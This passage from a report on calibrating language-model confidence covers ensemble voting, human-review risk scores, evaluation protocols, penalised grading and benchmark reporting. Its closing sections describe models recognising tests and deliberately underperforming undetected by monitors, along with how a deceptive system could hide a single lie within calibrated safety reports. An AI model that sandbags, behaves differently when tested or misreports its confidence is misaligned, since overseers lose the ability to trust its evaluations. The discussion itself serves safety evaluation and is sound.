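For Kohli's panel, this procedure would give unanimous answers a confidence of 0.91 and all others 0.63. With 319 unanimous items, the 0.91 figure is accurate to within about 3 percentage points. Rarer splits need more data, or the developer can merge them. In the example of three models that share a source on 40% of questions, the procedure would give unanimous answers a confidence of 0.88 and split answers 0.80.

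This corrects the pool's probability but not its answers. Kohli found that better voting rules didn't correct the answers either. Weighting the judges by their accuracy raised the panel's score from 72.0% to 72.2%. Dawid–Skene, an algorithm that estimates each judge's reliability from the pattern of votes, lowered it to 70.7%. Estimating reliability helped much more in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*. Kohli's judges were similarly accurate, so weighting them differently could make little difference.

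Like any recalibration, this works only for inputs similar to the labelled ones. The developer also needs to measure again whenever one of the models changes, since a new version may be more accurate but share more errors with the others.

#### A check that needs no labels

Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without labels. They ask two models separately about a pair of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must both have accepted a false one. If this happens on 6 of 100 pairs, both models accepted at least 6% of the false claims.

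The true figure may be much higher, because a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one doesn't contradict itself, so it could share many errors with another model and still pass the check. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, the check caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' text answers.

A classifier trained to find shared errors from the models' internal activations had an AUC of 0.82 on familiar data but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new datasets. It would therefore be least useful on new data, where labels are hardest to get.

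### Sorting cases by confidence and disagreement

Zhao and Liu (2025), in *A Confidence–Diversity Framework for Calibrating AI Judgement in Accessible Qualitative Coding Tasks*, combined stated confidence with disagreement to decide which cases people should review. Eight language models, four of which were versions of the other four that reasoned step by step, read 71 passages from interviews. For each passage, they decided which of ten themes it contained. Every decision then received a risk score:

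risk = 0.6 × (1 − average confidence) + 0.4 × diversity

Diversity is the entropy of the votes, scaled so that it is 0 when all eight models agree and 1 when they split four to four. The system accepts decisions with a risk below 0.25, sends those between 0.25 and 0.45 for a light check, and sends the rest for full review. If the average confidence is 0.9, a unanimous decision has a risk of 0.06. A single dissenter raises the risk to 0.28, enough for a light check, and an even split raises it to 0.46, enough for full review.

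The researchers report that the system accepted 35% of decisions and that fewer than 5% of those were wrong. But the majority vote was wrong on only 6.3% of all decisions, so the accepted ones may not have been much safer than average. They also say the system cuts manual effort by 65%, although half the decisions still needed full review and another 15% needed a light check.

Their most striking result, that confidence and diversity together explained 98% of the variation in agreement, is weak evidence of accuracy. The researchers calculated diversity and agreement from the same votes, so either one almost determines the other. The regression also had only ten data points, one for each theme. When they searched for the best weights, the one for confidence was zero. They kept that weight at 0.6 because this was easier to interpret and, they say, worked better on other datasets.

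The formula can't catch errors that all the models share. It accepts any unanimous decision with average confidence above 58%, even though language models often state much higher confidence when they are wrong. Zhao and Liu recommend that people check at least 20% of the decisions in every group, including the accepted ones. If the checkers choose those decisions at random and don't see the models' answers, they can find shared errors that neither confidence nor disagreement would reveal.

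## Where do calibration checks belong in evaluating a model?

Developers test a model before release and usually again after changing it, mostly for accuracy. A calibration check can reuse the same questions, because it needs only the model's confidence in each answer and whether the answer was right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that most current benchmarks can already supply both.

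### A protocol

1. Define the event that the confidence refers to.
2. Fix how to obtain the confidence.
3. Set aside one labelled dataset for recalibration and another for testing.
4. Report calibration together with discrimination and accuracy.
5. Repeat the test on slices and on unfamiliar data.
6. Repeat it after every round of post-training.
7. Keep checking a sample of answers once the model is in use.

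The first step is easy for multiple-choice questions and harder for agents, which carry out tasks by taking many actions. *Blind Spots* (2026), a comparison of small and frontier language models on command-line tasks, counts every attempt that ends in an error as a failure. This choice can determine whether an agent looks calibrated. Suppose an agent completes 60 of 100 attempts, and 20 of the other 40 crash. Its success rate is 60% if the crashes count and 75% if the analyst leaves them out. If the agent predicted 75%, it is overconfident by 15 points under the first count and perfectly calibrated under the second.

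The event can also be a single step or the whole task. If an agent needs 20 steps and each has a 98% chance of success, independently of the others, the task succeeds 67% of the time. If the agent estimates 99% for each step, its estimates imply an 82% chance for the task. An error of one point per step, which most tests would miss, becomes an error of 15 points for the task.

In *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) suggest evaluating long written answers by scoring each factual claim separately and treating differently worded answers with the same meaning as one answer. They warn that both steps can introduce errors.

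The second step includes the wording of the request, its timing and the number of samples. *Blind Spots* gave each model only the task instruction, asked five times for its probability of success before it started, and averaged the answers. Averaging is a sensible way to reduce noise, but it means the test measures the calibration of the average rather than of a single estimate. If single estimates vary around their average with a standard deviation of 0.1, a product that uses only one estimate will have a Brier score about 0.008 worse than the test result.

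The researchers also used no system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives a model in its product. A company should repeat the test with its own system prompt. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 is more willing than other recent Claude models to assert a falsehood when the system prompt steers it that way, even though it identifies the claim as false in its reasoning. A system prompt that demands a confident tone might also change the confidence a model states.

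The third step prevents a recalibration method from being evaluated on the data used to fit it. Isotonic regression gives each group of predictions a single confidence equal to the group's accuracy in the fitting data, so it has no calibration error on that data. The correction can only be tested on new data. Related cases, such as several photographs of the same road sign, should all go into the same dataset.

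### Reporting more than calibration

Even advocates of calibration sometimes confuse it with discrimination, which is how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense compare two models that are both right 90% of the time, and prefer the one whose confidence tracks correctness because it flags its errors. Hu and colleagues give a similar example. But if a leaderboard added only a column for expected calibration error (ECE), a model that is right 90% of the time could get a perfect score by giving every answer 90% confidence, which would flag none of its errors.

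Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also consider the AUC less useful for deployment than calibration measures. That is reasonable for someone who sets a threshold based on the consequences of errors, but not for someone who has time to check only a tenth of the answers and must choose which. Lee points out that reviewing the least confident answers would have misdirected reviewers for three of the six models in the authorship task. Lee also warns evaluators against treating a model's articulate self-correction as a sign of reliability.

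The fifth step is the slice test, which compares expected and observed errors in each group of inputs. For chatbots, one useful way to group inputs is by conversation length. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that models lose track of earlier messages in long conversations while their expressed confidence stays high, a problem that a test of single questions can't detect.

The sixth step is necessary because post-training often makes models overconfident, so a calibration result for an earlier version may not apply to the released one. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of 15 language models, found that more reasoning effort generally improved calibration, so a product with several effort settings also needs a result for each setting.

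Once a model is in use, someone has to check whether a sample of its answers is right. Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers a week with an average confidence of 0.98, and reviewers check 500 at random. If the model is calibrated, they should find about 10 errors. If they find 20 or more, it has probably become overconfident, because a calibrated model would reach 20 by chance less than once in five years of weekly checks. The sample has to include answers that the system accepted automatically, because confident errors end up among them.

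### How many cases does a test need?

If a model's true error rate is p, the chance that it makes no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. A model that makes no errors in n cases therefore has a 95% upper bound on its error rate of:

upper bound ≈ 3 / n

A test of 300 cases with no errors supports a claim of 99% accuracy, and a claim of 99.9% requires about 3,000. A single error raises the number of cases required by more than half.

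| Claimed accuracy | Cases needed with no errors | Cases needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 95 |
| 99% | 300 | 475 |
| 99.9% | 3,000 | 4,750 |
| 99.99% | 30,000 | 47,500 |

A test of the model's 99.9% confidence needs 3,000 answers given at that confidence. If the model is that sure of only one answer in ten, the test needs about 30,000 questions. A developer who wants the same assurance for each of ten separate slices needs ten times as many questions.

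The cases also have to be independent. Ten attempts at each of 300 tasks don't give 3,000 independent cases, because an agent that fails a task once will probably fail it again. *Blind Spots* accounts for this with a *bootstrap*, which draws whole tasks at random with replacement, recalculates the result, and does this 1,000 times. The spread of the results shows how much the score depends on which tasks were in the test.

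A model that is right exactly 99.9% of the time has only a 5% chance of passing such a test, with no errors in 3,000 cases. To pass nine times out of ten, its error rate would have to be about 1 in 28,000. An error-free result can therefore establish a minimum accuracy, but it is a poor way to check whether 99.9% is the right number. To check that, the developer could run 30,000 cases and compare the number of errors with the expected 30. A model that was wrong twice as often would make about 60 errors, more than five standard deviations above the expected number.

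Some failures are too rare for calibration checks to catch. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that frontier models can take actions at very low probabilities, which standard calibration measures don't detect. If a model takes a harmful action once in 100,000 attempts, a test of 3,000 attempts has a 97% chance of missing it.

### How right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess that could be right has a higher expected score than abstaining. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that language models still state falsehoods confidently after post-training because developers optimize them for tests that reward guessing. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine used right-or-wrong grading with no credit for abstaining. The tenth,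 WildBench, allows partial credit, but its rubric may still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains false claims.

Their remedy is to subtract points for errors and to state the penalty in the question. The model should answer only if its confidence is above a target t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If the answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is:

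p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t) = (p − t) / (1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so the break-even confidence is exactly t. With a target of 0.75, an error costs 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.2 on average, and one with a 70% chance loses 0.2. (The paper gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The first abstains on the remaining 40, while the second guesses and gets 10 right and 30 wrong.

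| Target confidence | Penalty per error | Score of the model that abstains | Score of the model that guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (right-or-wrong grading) | 0 | 60 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 60 | 40 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 60 | −20 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 60 | −200 |

The guesser wins only under the usual grading.

Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to include these penalties for wrong answers. They argue that a few separate hallucination tests would have little influence while dozens of prominent leaderboards reward guessing. They also want benchmarks to state the confidence target openly. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model does better under some penalties and a bold one under others, so no imperfect model can be best in general. Several exams for people already penalise wrong answers, including India's JEE and NEET entrance exams, and the American SAT did in earlier years.

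The method also lets evaluators test what Kalai and colleagues call *behavioural calibration*, without asking the model to state its confidence as a number. An evaluator asks the same questions with different confidence targets and compares the answers. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions at a target of 0.5 and gets 600 right, then answers 500 of those at a target of 0.75 and gets 470 right. Of the 200 answers it dropped, 130 (65%) were right. This is consistent with good calibration, because the model should have been between 50% and 75% confident in those answers. If 180 of them (90%) had been right, the model would have been too cautious.

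Training can also use a reward that averages over all confidence targets. Multiplying the scores at each target t by 1 − t gives a right answer 1 − t points and a wrong one −t. If a model with confidence c answers whenever t is below c, then averaging over all targets from 0 to 1 gives a right answer half of 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one minus half of c². These are half the rewards in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, so Kalai's proposal for tests and Damani's for training encourage the same behaviour.

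#### Objections

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that any target in a general benchmark is somewhat arbitrary, because the right penalty depends on the harm an error would do, which varies between users. They also acknowledge that sorting responses into three categories is crude, since a model can hedge, leave out a doubtful detail or ask a question, and that the language models used to grade some of these tests occasionally mark a bluff as correct.

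High targets also make scores noisy. At a target of 0.99, a wrong answer loses 99 points. A model that gets 1% of answers wrong would make about 10 errors in 1,000 questions, give or take 3, and each error lowers the total by 100 points compared with a correct answer. Chance alone would move the model's average score by about 0.3, where a perfect model scores 1. Targets of 0.5 to 0.9 are more practical for a leaderboard, but they provide little information about the very confident answers that matter most for safety.

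The behaviour also might not carry over to ordinary use, where people rarely state a penalty when they ask a question. A model could learn to abstain when the instructions mention points and keep guessing otherwise. Better grading can't remove every error either. Kalai and colleagues prove that a *base model*, one with no post-training, will make up some facts even if its training text contains no mistakes. Nobody can infer a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays, so the model can only memorize it. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear just once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The proof applies to models that are calibrated in a loose sense, meaning that statements they rate as likely appear in real text about as often as they predict. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would be a very poor model of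 the text.

### What the benchmarks measure

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, is the closest test in wide use to Kalai's scheme. Anthropic runs the public part of the test on new models without web access and reports the number of right answers minus wrong ones, with abstentions counting as 0. Subtracting one point for each wrong answer is the penalty Kalai's scheme sets for a confidence target of 0.5. The test fully matches the scheme only if the model is also told the penalty in the instructions.

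The penalty for wrong answers can change which model scores higher. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives the model a net score of 0.49, higher than the older Opus 4.8. Opus 5 gave 11% more right answers but also 6% more wrong ones. If those are percentage points, it gained 5 points overall with a penalty of 1 per error. It would have lost 7 points with a penalty of 3, and 43 with a penalty of 9. Opus 5 is therefore the better model for someone who would accept answers with a 50% chance of being right, while Opus 4.8 is better for someone who needs 75%.

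Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate" from this test. It is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

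This rate measures guessing and doesn't use confidence scores. Suppose one model answers all of 100 questions, gets 95 right and gives every answer 95% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, but its hallucination rate is 100%, because it answered all five questions it couldn't get right instead of abstaining. A second model gets 40 right and 6 wrong, abstains on 54, and gives each of its 46 answers 99% confidence. Its hallucination rate is 10%, although it made more errors and was overconfident by 12 points. The rate is still useful to someone who can't check answers and wants a model to abstain rather than guess, but it is misleading without the model's accuracy next to it.

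General ability doesn't guarantee a good result on the test. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) found that MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b, both strong on general benchmarks at the time, scored poorly because they guessed so often, while the older Llama 3.1 405B did well.

*Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very difficult questions from many fields, comes closer to measuring calibration. Its leaderboard lists a calibration error beside each model's accuracy, and Hu and colleagues cite it as a step in the right direction. But the main score still rewards guessing, because the exam is one of the nine benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining.

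The calibration error on such a hard test also depends heavily on accuracy. When *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) introduced the test, the best model answered about 8% of the questions correctly. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. If both models had given every answer 90% confidence, the calibration error would have fallen from 0.82 to 0.16, even though neither model's confidence would have shown which answers were more likely to be right. A falling calibration error on this test may therefore mean only that models have become more accurate.

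*ConfidenceBench* scores stated confidence directly, using the Brier score on 200 private questions. The most accurate of the 15 models it tested did not have the best Brier score, and several did worse than a baseline that guesses at random and states its true chance of being right. For example, with four options, a random guesser who always states 25% confidence has a Brier score of 0.19, while a model that is right 70% of the time but always states 95% has a worse score of 0.27.

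Two of the models beat the human tester, but one person is a weak baseline. The test is also too small to show much about very high confidence, because a model that got all 200 questions right could still have an error rate of 1.5%.

### What developers publish

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 included calibration curves and documented how reinforcement learning from human feedback affected them. Hu and colleagues write that no major model release since then has explicitly evaluated calibration. They surveyed the reports for about 25 releases from ten developers and found no calibration measures in any. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reached the same conclusion from a smaller set of nine, though they say they may have missed isolated cases.

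Hu and colleagues published their claim in November 2026, but the newest models in their survey from the three best-known developers are GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. Later system cards, the safety and performance reports that developers publish with a model, mostly support the claim. Neither Anthropic's card for Opus 5 nor its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has a section on calibration. Both cards measure factual accuracy with AA-Omniscience. That benchmark tests a model's decisions at one confidence threshold, so it can't show whether the model is right 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence.

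The Opus 5 card includes a test named "Overconfidence". A colleague gives the model a faulty command for an unfamiliar program and asks it to do something similar. The model scores well, on a scale from 1 to 5, if it reads the documentation before running anything. Opus 5 scored close to the maximum. But Anthropic also reports in the card "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. These findings are compatible because checking a manual is a different skill from stating an accurate probability. A reliability diagram would have shown how large the problem with confident answers is.

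The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures errors but not confidence. OpenAI reran conversations in which users had reported a factual mistake, and counted how often the new model made any error and how often it repeated the reported one. The Next Web (2026) reported that the hallucination rate fell from 12.2% to 4.2%. These figures can't be compared with the rates from AA-Omniscience, which have a different denominator. OpenAI warns that the rerun conversations are unusually prone to errors, so the rates don't apply to ordinary use.

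The newest Google model in either survey is Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the claim is unsettled for Gemini 4. The surveys also don't cover the models that OpenAI and Anthropic released in November. With those exceptions, the claim holds if "calibration" means comparing stated probabilities with results. Developers do sometimes measure calibration. OpenAI did so in 2024 when it introduced SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and found that every model it tested overstated its confidence.

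Calibration checks belong in a model's evaluation because calibration can't be assumed to improve as models do. As evidence, Hu and colleagues cite a study by Cao and others in which models with 70 billion parameters were no better calibrated than models with half a billion. But that study looked at how errors build up as a model generates text, which is different from stated confidence. On stated confidence, *ConfidenceBench* found that larger models were generally better calibrated, though newer ones weren't always. A developer could determine whether its own model is well calibrated with a few thousand labelled questions.

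Another objection is that users prefer direct answers to hedged ones. Hu and colleagues reply that a developer can measure confidence without displaying it. The system can use it to decide when to search for more information or bring in a person, and still give the user a plain answer.

### The comparison with medicine

Researchers who publish clinical prediction models already have a reporting checklist, TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 update of a 2015 guideline. It covers models that predict a diagnosis or an outcome, whether they use traditional statistics or machine learning. Authors are expected to assess calibration as well as discrimination, and to report performance for important patient subgroups. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want something similar for language models, with a calibration score beside every benchmark result and reviewers who treat a missing score as a flaw in the method.

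A reporting guideline applies only to what researchers publish, and a company can sell a model without publishing a full evaluation. Hospitals had used the Epic Sepsis Model for years before an independent team plotted its calibration.

Calibration is also easier to check in medicine. A sepsis model predicts one event in one kind of patient, so "calibrated" has a definite meaning. A general-purpose language model answers questions about law, code and cooking, and can be overconfident in one and underconfident in another. A developer could publish calibration results for a set of common uses, but a hospital or law firm would still need to test the model on its own cases.

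### When the model recognises a test

All of these checks assume that a model reports its confidence the same way in a test as in use, which may not hold if the model can tell the two apart. Before Anthropic released Opus 5, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave it pairs of transcripts, one from real use and one an artificial reproduction. When asked, Opus 5 picked out the real one 95% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.7. Unprompted, it mentioned that it might be in a test in only 9.8% of runs in one evaluation and 2.8% in another. But the institute cautions that models may recognise a test, and act on that knowledge, without saying so.

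Anthropic found signs of this when it translated the internal activations of an early version of Opus 5 into words. During a task about auditing expenses, the translation mentioned a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's output did. In other cases, the translations suggested that the model was making up a fact as it stated it.

This makes a good result on a recognisable test weaker evidence than the sample size suggests, though it doesn't show that Opus 5 changes its stated confidence in tests. Three thousand clean cases bound the error rate only for similar cases, and a model's belief that it is being tested could make the test cases unlike those in real use. The best protection is to check random answers from real use, where the model has less reason to suspect a test. Evaluators can also compare stated confidence with signals that are harder for a model to adjust, such as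 agreement between samples or a classifier that reads its activations.

Calibration checks can't detect a model that underperforms on purpose. If a model could complete 90% of a set of dangerous tasks, but predicts a 20% success rate, completes 20% and deliberately fails the others, its prediction is perfectly calibrated. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when instructed to underperform in an evaluation, could do so without its monitors detecting it.

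Critch and Krueger are more hopeful in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), a research agenda known as ARCHES. They remark that calibrated safety reports may be harder for a deceptive system to produce. This is plausible when reports are frequent and people can observe the outcomes. If a system declares 10,000 actions safe with 99.9% confidence in each, about 10 should turn out to be unsafe. A system that lied about 100 of them would produce about 110 failures, and anyone who kept count would notice. But a system that lied about only one would produce about 11, which is well within the range of chance, so calibration offers almost no protection against a single lie, even one about the most important action.
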